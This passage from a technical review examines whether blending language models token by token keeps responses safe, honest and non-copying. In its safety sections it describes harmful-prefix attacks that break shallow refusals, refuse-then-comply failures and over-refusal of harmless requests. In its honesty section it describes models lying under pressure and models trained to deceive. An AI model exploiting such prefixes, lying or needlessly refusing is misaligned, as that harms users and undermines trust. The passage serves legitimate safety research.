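For free text, developers blend in a model that they believe is safer and measure how often the system refuses harmful requests. Opening with a refusal is not enough. Refusal consistency means declining a harmful request and not supplying the content later in the same response:

$$\Pr(\text{consistent refusal}) = \Pr(\text{declines}) \times \Pr(\text{no harmful content afterwards} \mid \text{declines})$$

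Blending the first few tokens mainly raises the first factor. The second factor depends on how a model continues a refusal that another model may have started.

Almost all the published experiments on this subject use a safe model to repair an unsafe one. They show how far safe behaviour carries over to the unsafe model, but they don't test whether two safe models stay safe when blended.

### Safety in the first few tokens

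Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Using harmful answers to 330 requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, they compared the next-token predictions of Llama and Gemma chat models with those of their base models, which had no safety training. In both families, the KL divergence between the chat and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

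A second experiment shows why a small change at the start of a response is enough. The base model Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers started its response with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4 per cent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1 per cent. Ordinary text rarely refuses something and then provides it, so even a model without safety training tends to carry on refusing. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making such openings likely. The chat version of the model began 96.1 per cent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

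Training seldom touches what comes after other openings. People don't write example responses that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that the training could penalise. If $h$ is a harmful response and $h_1$ its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

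Training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first factor, leaving the second at 1. The resulting model is safe on its own, but it always responds unsafely after a single token that it would not normally produce.

Qi and colleagues measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses when supplied with the start of a harmful answer. The rate rose from zero with no supplied tokens to 42.1 per cent with five and 57.0 per cent with 40. In a blend, the other model can supply those tokens.

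Blending two safe models could produce unsafe responses if the models refuse in different ways. Suppose one always begins "To keep people safe, I won't explain this" and the other always begins "Sorry". "To" is a safe opening for the first model, but in the second model's training data it nearly always introduces instructions. Suppose the second model continues "To" with instructions half the time. In an equal linear blend, the first model supplies the opening word half the time, and the second supplies the next word in half of those cases, so one response in eight starts to give instructions. The response can still be safe if the models then return to refusing, but a model that is safe only in its opening tokens often won't.

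The evidence from Qi and colleagues comes from models that answer immediately. The pattern is less simple in newer reasoning models, which write out their working first. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measured how clearly a model's internal state separates responses that will end in refusal from those that will end in compliance. In all the models it covers, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the separation was high at the first token, dropped during the reasoning and recovered towards the end. *First Token Matters* (2026) places the failure of refusals at the start of reasoning and adds a learned signal there to prevent it. Blending only the first few tokens would act at an important point in such a model, but the model would then write a long stretch of reasoning without blending before its answer.

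### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Each of their 256 safety examples contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the cases, the model learns to refuse immediately. In the other half, it is given the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learns to break off and refuse. The resulting text is incoherent, with a sentence of instructions running into "I cannot fulfill your request", so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce it. To keep the model useful, they gave these examples a fifth of the weight in training and gave the rest to the model's original answers to harmless requests.

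| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model, % harmful | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After recovery training, % harmful | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Accuracy on school mathematics fell only slightly, from 25.5 to 25.2 per cent. The experiment is the most direct evidence that developers can train for safety on off-path prefixes. However, the only prefixes it used were plainly harmful answers, so it didn't test half-finished refusals in another model's style.

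Applying safety training to later positions in a response is also not enough by itself. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) applies a safety penalty at every position, but only to 50 safety-related tokens in the vocabulary. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this lowered the average rate of harmful responses across seven benchmarks from 4.59 to 1.48 per cent. But the model trains on responses it has written itself, so the penalty covers few of the openings that only another model in the blend would write.

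### Blending a safer model into the response

An early method came from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, who blended a model with a more cautious copy of itself. To make the copy, they had the original model answer 36 harmful requests, kept the answers that GPT-4 recognised as refusals, and fine-tuned on those. During decoding, both models rank the possible next tokens. The decoder reads down the two lists until at least five tokens appear in both, discards everything else, and scores the remaining tokens by

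$$p_{\text{orig}}(a \mid s) + 3\,\big[p_{\text{copy}}(a \mid s) - p_{\text{orig}}(a \mid s)\big] = 3\,p_{\text{copy}}(a \mid s) - 2\,p_{\text{orig}}(a \mid s)$$

If the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.2, and the cautious copy gives them 0.2 and 0.7, the blended scores are −0.8 and 1.7, which strongly favors "Sorry". The original model's weight is negative, which pushes the scores past the copy's probabilities. This is therefore not a linear blend, and the shared risk bound for linear blends doesn't cover it. After two tokens, the original model continues alone.

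On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, the share of HEx-PHI requests that the system didn't refuse fell from 17 to 1 per cent, where any response containing a refusal phrase counted as a refusal. Xu and colleagues also report that the system first refused and then agreed in 31 of 250 responses. They call these cases rare, but 12 per cent is a high rate for a failure that this method can't detect.

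*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses the safer model throughout the response. That model, TinyLlama-1.1B, is a small model that drafts the tokens and is fine-tuned on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. The large model computes its own probabilities for several drafted positions in parallel. The decoder combines both models' probabilities and checks each drafted token against the result. It also tracks the match ratio, the share of recent tokens on which the small model and the combination agree.

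A high match ratio suggests a harmless request, since both models would answer it similarly. The decoder then favors tokens that both models rank highly and gives the small model a weight of 0.3 (for Llama 2). When the ratio is low, the decoder widens the list of candidates to include the top tokens from either model and raises the small model's weight to 0.8. The wider list matters because the large model may rank a refusal token too low to appear on a shared list.

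The method's main test started each response with harmful text, as Qi and colleagues did, and an AI judge scored the results. Only the small model had been trained to handle responses that start this way.

| Harmful tokens supplied | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat alone, % harmful | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| With SafeDecoding | 33.9 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| With Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 3.6 | 5.8 | 9.7 |

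SafeDecoding made almost no difference here because its cautious copy of the model had learned to refuse at the start of a response, and these responses had already started. One model that could recover from a bad prefix was enough to make most of the blend's responses safe, provided that it kept a large weight when the two models disagreed. This approach reduced performance in mathematics, where a 13-billion-parameter Llama fell from 32.3 to 26.5 on the paper's measure.

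Both methods need models that share a vocabulary, but Chawla and colleagues designed AlignBeam for models that don't. At each blended step, it turns the anchor's 50 most likely tokens into text and looks for a single token with the same text in the other model's vocabulary. By default, it drops tokens without a match (about 12 per cent for models from different families) and averages the two models' probabilities for the rest. It cannot select a token outside the anchor's top 50 at these steps, however high the token's probability under the other model, so the rule is stricter than a plain linear blend.

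AlignBeam starts each of its three candidate responses with a different one of the three best first tokens. It extends each response with blended tokens, always taking the top-scoring token. The less safe model then finishes all three alone, and a small judge model picks one.

### AlignBeam's results

Chawla and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were specialists whose training had left them with weak safety, and two were general base models. They blended each model with the same anchor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and gave the two equal weight. The blend covered six tokens for every model except the mathematics specialist, for which it covered 20. Each cell gives the percentage for the model alone and then for the blend.

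| Model | AdvBench, refusal phrases | AdvBench, judged harmless | WildJailbreak, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 40.2 → 91.7 | 59.2 → 99.0 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 78.5 → 98.1 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 → 80.6 | 46.9 → 91.3 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 → 94.4 | 52.5 → 98.3 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9 → 95.8 | 95.6 → 99.4 | 16.1 → 20.9 |
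| Average | 38.1 → 91.5 | 66.5 → 97.2 | 19.5 → 21.0 |

The repair worked well on AdvBench, which consists of short, direct requests, for all four models that needed it. Very few blended tokens were necessary. With Llama-3.1-8B and a weight of 0.85 on the anchor, the AdvBench refusal rate was 30.4 per cent with no blended tokens after the choice of opening candidates, 92.7 per cent with three, and 97.3 per cent with twenty. This agrees with what Qi and colleagues found about early tokens, though the test covers only one pair of models.

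WildJailbreak wraps its requests in several sentences of framing, and the average gain on it was 1.5 points. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the harmful part of the response often comes after the blended opening. The finance model's refusals fell from 42.7 to 33.2 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the anchor's wording, which the phrase list misses, and say the judge's score rose. But in their full table, that score fell slightly, from 43.2 to 41.4, so there is no sign that the blend made this model safer on WildJailbreak.

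The mathematics model, which refused and then complied after six blended tokens, is the clearest case of inconsistent refusal. Its training hadn't taught it what should follow "I cannot help with that". Extending the blend to 20 tokens substantially reduced this behavior but didn't eliminate it.

Two features of the set-up may hide more cases like this. First, the safety tests stop every response at 150 tokens. Second, if the blended opening contains a standard refusal phrase, AlignBeam limits the continuation to the number of blended tokens plus 20, because base models tend to ramble after a refusal. This limit is sensible in a deployed system, but with six blended tokens, it ended many refusals after about 26 more tokens, before the less safe model had much chance to contradict them.

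It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the anchor's safety training. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with its base version, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 69.4 per cent of AdvBench requests, compared with 17.5 per cent on its own. They attribute this to the search over candidates. But removing the judge that selects among the candidates raised refusals slightly, to 97.9 per cent, so the judge's selection is probably not the cause. The base anchor may itself refuse often, as the related Qwen3-8B-Base does.

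Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on XSTest rose from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent, but this may overstate how much of the anchor's excess caution carried over. The benchmark's 450 prompts include harmful ones for contrast, and another run with the same listed settings had a refusal rate of only 24.4 per cent. On a set of 100 entirely harmless requests, refusals rose from 10 to 26 per cent. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by 0.4 points, but Chawla and colleagues measured that with a single candidate and a more permissive prompt for the anchor, so the figure doesn't measure how the safer setting affects accuracy.

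### Counting phrases and judging responses

The AdvBench columns above differ by almost 30 points for the unblended models. The phrase count counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of 22 expressions, such as "I cannot", "sorry" or "illegal". The judge, another AI model, classifies responses as harmful or harmless. Base models often answer with repetitive or meaningless text, which the judge classifies as harmless but the phrase count doesn't count as a refusal.

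*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses four labels: refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text. This avoids a problem with using only two labels, where a blend that garbles a model's output can appear to have made the model safer.

Counting refusals by matching set phrases can also miss refusals that are worded differently. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the anchor for Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on AdvBench measured this way fell from 17.5 to 7.1 per cent, while the share of responses judged harmless rose from 52.5 to 99.6 per cent. The system was refusing nearly every prompt, but in words that weren't on the phrase list, which includes "I cannot" but not "I can't".

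Phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals in current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching at the start of responses with the agreed verdict of two AI judges, over a large set of mostly harmless prompts. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8 per cent and the judges gave 20.9 per cent, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0 per cent and the judges gave 11.5 per cent, because the model declines in conversational language that phrase matching misses.

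A decoding method can look much worse under one measure of false refusals than under another. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* reports that SafeDecoding raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's false refusal rate on XSTest from 26.8 to 65.6 per cent when refusals were counted by phrase. When a judge identified them, the rate rose only from 20.0 to 28.4 per cent.

Measuring refusal consistency requires a judge that reads the whole response and has explicit rules for mixed cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an evasive reply with no usable content as a refusal. The first rule matters most for blends, because one model can start a refusal and the other can then switch to complying.

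### Tests with two safe models

A search found no dedicated study that directly tests blending two individually safe models, including pairs with different refusal styles. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025), whose method switches between models within a response, calls safety in such systems a critical question for future research. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* describes safety blending as a way for a safety-tuned small model to guide a larger one.

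In Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every AdvBench request, both alone and when SafeDecoding blended it with a more cautious copy of itself. GPT-4 gave the responses the lowest possible harm score in both cases. This was an easy test of blending, since the two models presumably refused in much the same words.

In an appendix, Chawla and colleagues test a harder case by applying AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has its own safety training and a different refusal style from the Qwen anchor. On AdvBench, the share of responses judged harmless fell from 99.8 to 99.6 per cent, a difference of one response in 520. On Sorry-Bench, it rose from 83.6 to 86.1 per cent. On WildJailbreak, it fell from 62.2 to 52.0 per cent, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that the anchor disrupts the model's handling of long prompts.

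That drop looks like the failure the theory predicts, but a low anchor score on WildJailbreak would be a simpler explanation, because even a per-response mixture would then have scored below the better model. The paper doesn't report the anchor's own score, so the last column below gives the score at which each blend would equal the plain average of its two models. The second row is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on wealth-management conversations.

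| Model blended with the Qwen anchor | Alone | Blended | Anchor score that would make this an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.2 | 52.0 | 41.8 |
| Wealth-management version | 81.4 | 62.9 | 44.4 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 43.2 | 41.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.6 | 32.6 | 37.6 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 22.5 | 27.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.2 | 25.6 | 32.0 |

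All seven values lie between 32 and 44. An anchor that handled about two in five of these prompts correctly would roughly account for every row, without any special harm from blending. Such an anchor would not be individually safe on WildJailbreak. This calculation is only a consistency check, because AlignBeam blends just the opening and then selects among candidates. The data also need checking, because two tables in the paper give refusal-phrase rates of 35.6 and 99.0 per cent on AdvBench for what appears to be the same blend of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen anchor.

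A direct test would give the same requests to each model alone and to the blend, then check their full-length responses for harm from start to finish. If the blend gave harmful responses more often than either model, that would be clear evidence that blending can make responses less safe. To look for the cause, researchers could adapt the procedure of Qi and colleagues by starting each model's response with the first few tokens of the other model's refusal, rather than those of a harmful answer, and counting how often it goes on to comply.

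## Honesty and consistency in blended models

A response that refuses a request and then complies contradicts itself. A blend can also fail without contradicting itself, by stating something false or something that differs from what the models represent as true.

### Truth, honesty and consistency

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) defines truthfulness as stating what is objectively true and honesty as stating what one believes. Consistency is a separate property that depends on whether the parts of a response agree. Suppose a drug trial found no benefit, but a model learned from a mistaken article that the trial did find one. If the model writes "The trial found a benefit", the statement is honest but false. If it writes "The trial found no benefit" because the user seems to want that answer, the statement is true but dishonest. The response "The trial found a benefit, so it found nothing"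 is inconsistent whatever the trial found.

A response can be consistent because it dishonestly defends an earlier mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often got wrong. The models then supported their wrong answers with more false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. In a blend, one model could make the first mistake and the other could justify it.

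To measure honesty, a tester needs to know what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They then pressure the model to state a falsehood, and count a lie if its statement contradicts its neutral answers. If the neutral answers conflict with each other, they record "no belief", which never counts as a lie. A blend of two models that disagree would often be recorded this way, so its measured rate of lying could drop without its statements becoming more honest.

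### Why a blend has no single set of beliefs

If one model represents a claim as true and the other as false, the blend contradicts one of them whichever way it answers. The blend has no third network with its own representation of the claim.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way to test whether a system acts as if it had one belief. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in medicine, a social deduction game and the prediction of social-science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, while weaker models were less predictable.

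A blend of two capable models could fail this test. Suppose model A estimates a 90 per cent chance that a patient has a disease, and model B estimates 10 per cent. Each recommends a medical test if its estimate exceeds a threshold in its instructions. In separate one-word answers, an equal linear blend recommends the medical test half the time, whether the threshold is 30 or 70 per cent. In a quarter of such pairs of answers, it recommends the medical test at the 70 per cent threshold but not at the 30 per cent threshold, which no single degree of belief would justify.

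The difficulty does not arise when both models agree on a claim. A tester could establish each model's beliefs separately, keep only the shared ones, and count how often the blend contradicts them.

Even a single model's beliefs are hard to verify. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false in that context. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. They then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm in their written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning detected lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Three detectors based on internal activations or token probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

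Both kinds of detector would face an extra problem in a blend, because two models would write the reasoning together and a detector trained on one model's activations wouldn't cover the other's. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shifted meaningfully as it reasoned, and in a blend each model would be reading reasoning that the other had partly written.

### Two models that each report their own trial correctly

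Blending two models can produce a false statement even if neither model makes one alone. Suppose two trials tested the same drug. The Oslo trial found a benefit and the Lima trial didn't. Model A always writes the true statement "The Oslo trial found a benefit", and model B always writes the true statement "The Lima trial found no benefit".

Now suppose that A, given the opening "The Lima trial found", wrongly continues with "a benefit" with probability $q_A$. Given "The Oslo trial found", B wrongly continues with "no benefit" with probability $q_B$. A linear blend with weight $w$ on A can go wrong in two ways:

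- A names Oslo and B completes the sentence wrongly, with probability $w(1-w)\,q_B$.
- B names Lima and A completes the sentence wrongly, with probability $(1-w)\,w\,q_A$.

The total is

$$\Pr(\text{error}) = w(1-w)(q_A + q_B)$$

When $w = 0.5$ and $q_A = q_B = 0.4$, the blend is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A response that makes five such claims independently has a 67 per cent chance of containing at least one error, whereas a per-response mixture makes no such errors.

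A consistency check would miss these errors, because "The Lima trial found a benefit" doesn't contradict itself. Whether the statement is also dishonest depends on why A writes "a benefit". If A has no information about the Lima trial, it is guessing. If A answers correctly when asked about the trial directly, but still writes "a benefit" after B's opening, the blend has stated something that both models represent as false.

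The formula predicts that errors peak at middle weights, which researchers could test. In the example, the error rate is 7.2 per cent at $w = 0.1$, 20 per cent at $w = 0.5$ and 7.2 per cent again at $w = 0.9$. The peak stays at 0.5 even if only one of the models continues badly. Real models also make errors alone, so researchers would need to compare the blend's error rate with a straight line between the two models' own rates, which is what a per-response mixture would give. A hump above that line would be evidence that switching between models causes errors.

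The test has to sample tokens at random because a greedy decoder, which always takes the most probable token, would follow whichever model had more weight and make no errors in this example. Logit averaging would also do better here than the linear blend. If the model with knowledge of a trial assigns a 1 per cent probability to the wrong result and the other model assigns it 40 per cent, equal logit averaging produces the wrong result 7.6 per cent of the time and the linear blend 20.5 per cent. That advantage requires one model to be confidently right. In the physicist-and-author experiment, where the two prompts suited different completions, multiplying probabilities token by token favoured bland openings.

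### Accuracy in long responses

The closest measurements are of accuracy. Yun and colleagues found that averaging two models at every token can make long answers less accurate even when it doesn't harm short ones. On a set of general-knowledge questions, their blend of Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B scored 69.4 per cent when answering directly, compared with 68.9 for the better of the two models. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the blend scored 73.4 per cent and the better model 76.9.

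Much, but not all, of the damage comes from blending models that divide words into tokens differently. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B divide more than 99 per cent of 5,000 common words in the same way. Averaging the two models at every token raised accuracy on competition mathematics to 54.0 per cent, from 49.8 for the better model, but lowered it on school mathematics from 85.9 to 80.0.

To avoid the damage, Yun and colleagues built SAFE, which averages the models' predictions only at selected points. One model drafts five tokens, and the others check them. SAFE averages at the first drafted token that lacks sufficient support from the models and follows text ending at a token boundary for every model. On competition mathematics, SAFE averaged predictions for only 3.8 per cent of tokens when blending Qwen2.5 and InternLM3. The blend scored 77.4 per cent, 2.6 points above the better model alone.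 One model writes almost the whole response, so SAFE also greatly reduces handovers. The experiments used greedy decoding, so they don't test the random switching in the two-trial example.

Gan and colleagues describe how the effects of a single bad token can spread. In their illustration, a guide model supplies a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus. The main model continues from the wrong equation and its uncertainty rises, so it uses the guide more often. The guide supplies 28 per cent of the tokens, compared with 12 per cent when its guidance is reliable. Across model pairs, more guidance was associated with lower scores on school mathematics, on XSTest and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

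The correlation between more guidance and lower scores doesn't show that guidance itself does the harm, because a main model that struggles will both receive more guidance and score worse. When the researchers capped guidance at 15 per cent of tokens, scores fell for all four pairs they tested. Their linear blend, BlendIn, raised one pair's score on the full TruthfulQA test from 46 to 47 per cent compared with accepting the guide's tokens outright, and left two others unchanged at 48 and 44 per cent, with margins of error of 3.4 points.

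They also varied the blending weight for one pair, which is close to the test suggested by the two-trial example. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the guide, TruthfulQA accuracy was 47, 42 and 42 per cent. But the comparison can't show whether errors peak at intermediate weights, because it has no results for either model alone and its figures don't match the main results. It gives 30 per cent for the automatic weight, while the main results give 47 per cent for what appears to be the same setting. The main models also had no alignment training, so these aren't blends of two honest models.

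### Whether a model can correct another's start

The case for blending is that a language model processes the whole prefix before each token, so it can correct a bad start. This would make $q_A$ and $q_B$ small. SAFE's gains show that combining models can raise accuracy, and experiments on interrupted reasoning suggest that some models recover very well.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, invented facts and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine models. Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time, often after writing "Wait" and questioning the inserted text. The researchers also disturbed one model's reasoning about a third of the way through and had another model continue. QwQ-32B solved 97.1 per cent of problems in most of its attempts when it continued from a model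 with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 99.3 per cent when it continued from its own reasoning. The small model managed only 67.1 per cent when it continued from QwQ-32B. These figures are favourable to recovery, because the test included only problems that every model had already solved alone.

Expressions of doubt seem to matter for accuracy. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the share of sentences that expressed doubt fell from about 15 to 8 per cent, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. A blend might also lose accuracy if one model's confident style led the other to check its reasoning less.

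Recovery is much weaker when the misleading text comes first. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose reasoning began with irrelevant or incorrect material. The models could usually identify irrelevant material when asked, but their accuracy fell sharply when it appeared in their own reasoning. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages. In a blend, the other model contributes from the first token, although most of its contribution should be relevant.

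Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, come closest to measuring $q_A$ and $q_B$. They cut off a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems after 25, 50 and 75 per cent, measured by log-probability, and had a weaker model finish them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the score each model gets on its own in brackets.

| Started by | Finished by | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
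|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1) | Gemma-3-1B (36.3) | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1) | Llama-3.1-8B (47.8) | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8) | Gemma-3-1B (36.3) | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8) | Llama-3.1-8B (47.8) | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

In three cases, solutions that a stronger model started and Llama-3.1-8B finished were less accurate than either model's own. Continued solutions used a different prompt, which may explain part of the drop. The finishing model's ability seems to matter more than differences between model families, to which Lu and colleagues largely attribute poor handovers. Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemma-3-1B at finishing every kind of start, including Gemma's. Each of these solutions had only one handover, while a linear blend can have hundreds.

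### Truthfulness scores and what they measure

Some methods that combine models at every token have produced large gains in truthfulness. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) took the change that chat training had made to a 7-billion-parameter model's logits and added it to the logits of a 70-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. This raised the large model's share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 60.0 to 92.3 per cent, above the 85.8 per cent of its own chat version. The combination gave answers that were both true and informative 85.1 per cent of the time, more often than any of its components, including the small chat model (81.3 per cent) and the large model alone (53.9 per cent).

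The gain in truthfulness may come more from style than from knowledge. The tokens whose probability rose most came from phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". When Liu and colleagues increased the weight on the added change, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at a weight of 0.4 and then fell as the model declined more questions.

Newer results are less encouraging. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested 15 methods, mostly on models that already had chat training. In the main comparison, no method that adjusted token predictions beat a small change in sampling temperature. One of them, contrastive decoding, uses the difference between two sets of predictions. As its weight rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76 to 42 per cent, while truthfulness showed no trend.

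The scores also depend on which AI judge marks the answers. One judge passed 61.1 per cent of a stored set of TruthfulQA answers, and another passed 39.4 per cent of the same set. When a model revised its answers after criticising them, its score rose by 3.1 points under the first judge and fell by 3.9 under the second. Differences of a few points between a blend and its components could therefore come from the choice of judge.

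Judging whether a model's statements are true, even perfectly, does not measure its honesty. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A blend could likewise gain accuracy by drawing on two models' knowledge while contradicting what both represent as true. None of these blending experiments checked the component models' beliefs or started with two models known to be honest, so nobody has directly tested the 20 per cent error rate calculated in the two-trial example.

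## Limiting how far a blend may drift from a safe model

Copying is easier to measure than honesty, because a program can compare a response with the original text. Copyright has therefore become a test case for blending, and research on it has produced a different kind of guarantee. This guarantee requires one policy to be safe on its own and the blend's distribution over whole responses to stay close to that policy's. It doesn't require every policy to be safe at off-path prefixes.

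### Near access-freeness

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned the idea of access into a mathematical requirement. For each copyrighted work $C$, they take a safe model that had no access to it, for instance because developers left $C$ out of its training data. A policy $\pi$ is $k$-near access-free on a prompt $x$ if, for every $C$,

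$$\Delta\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\text{safe}_C(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le k$$

Here $\Delta$ is a measure of divergence between distributions over whole responses. It can be the KL divergence or the maximum log-ratio:

$$D_{\max}(P \,\|\, Q) = \max_y \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Natural logarithms give $k$ in nats. Vyas and colleagues use base 2, which gives bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The requirement always compares the blend with the safe model on the same prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, the safe model copies the poem too, so the requirement permits the copy. For the same reason, an anchor model gives no protection against a prompt that makes the anchor itself respond harmfully.

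### Two models that memorised different texts

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and train one model on each half. Either model may copy from its own half, so neither is safe for every work, but for any given work, the model trained on the other half is safe.

The CP-Delta algorithm combines two models into a policy that stays close to both. The version for KL divergence is the whole-response product with equal weights, and its divergence from either model is at most $-2\ln\Omega(x)$, where $\Omega(x)$ is the models' whole-response overlap. The version for the maximum log-ratio gives each response the smaller of the two models' probabilities and then normalises.

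Suppose each model recites its own memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution they share. Both versions of CP-Delta then remove the memorised texts completely, because each text has probability 0 under the model that didn't memorise it.

Computing this over whole responses is impractical for language models, so Vyas and colleagues applied the formula to each token. For KL divergence, this means logit averaging with equal weights, which can bring the copying back. Suppose the prefix matches the opening of a text that only one model memorised, and there are only two possible next tokens. The memorising model gives the text's next token a probability of 0.9999, and the other model gives it 0.05. The geometric means are 0.224 for the memorised token and 0.010 for the alternative, so after normalising, the blend copies with probability 96 per cent. The models' overlap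 at this prefix, which is the sum of the two means, is only 0.23, but logit averaging removes this factor by dividing by it.

Vyas and colleagues measured the token-level divergence on ordinary web text, using models of 125 and 350 million parameters. For the larger models, the KL divergence from the blend to the more distant component averaged 0.058 bits per token, compared with an entropy of 3.2 bits per token. They reason that if every token stays near these averages, the probability of copying falls exponentially with the length of the text, but they acknowledge that the assumption won't hold strictly. It is least plausible on memorised passages. In the example above, the blend diverges from the non-memorising model by 3.9 bits at a single token, 67 times the measured average.

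### Weights that depend on the history

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, showed that this failure occurs in practice and proposed a remedy, CP-Fuse. At each prefix $s$, CP-Fuse chooses the next-token distribution $p$ that minimises the larger of two numbers, one for each model:

$$\max_{i \in \{1,2\}} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \ln \frac{P(s)}{P_i(s)} \Big]$$

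$P(s)$ and $P_i(s)$ are the probabilities that the blend and model $i$, respectively, gave to the tokens so far. The logarithm measures how far the text has already drifted from model $i$, and the KL term adds the drift expected from the next token. The solution is a form of logit averaging whose weights change with the prefix.

Abad and colleagues prove that this rule has a balancing property when both models give every token some probability. Suppose the text so far is more probable under $\pi_1$ than under $\pi_2$. If the gap $\ln P_1(s) - \ln P_2(s)$ is smaller than $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1)$ at that prefix, the rule sets the weights so that the extended text has the same expected log-probability under both models. Otherwise, the gap is too large for one token to close on average, and the blend draws the next token from $\pi_2$ alone.

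Suppose the gap starts at zero and the two models make the same predictions as in the example above at four positions in a row. Each copied token widens the gap by $\ln(0.9999/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats. The table shows the probability of copying the next token.

| Tokens copied so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| CP-Fuse | 75% | 51% | 26% | 5% |

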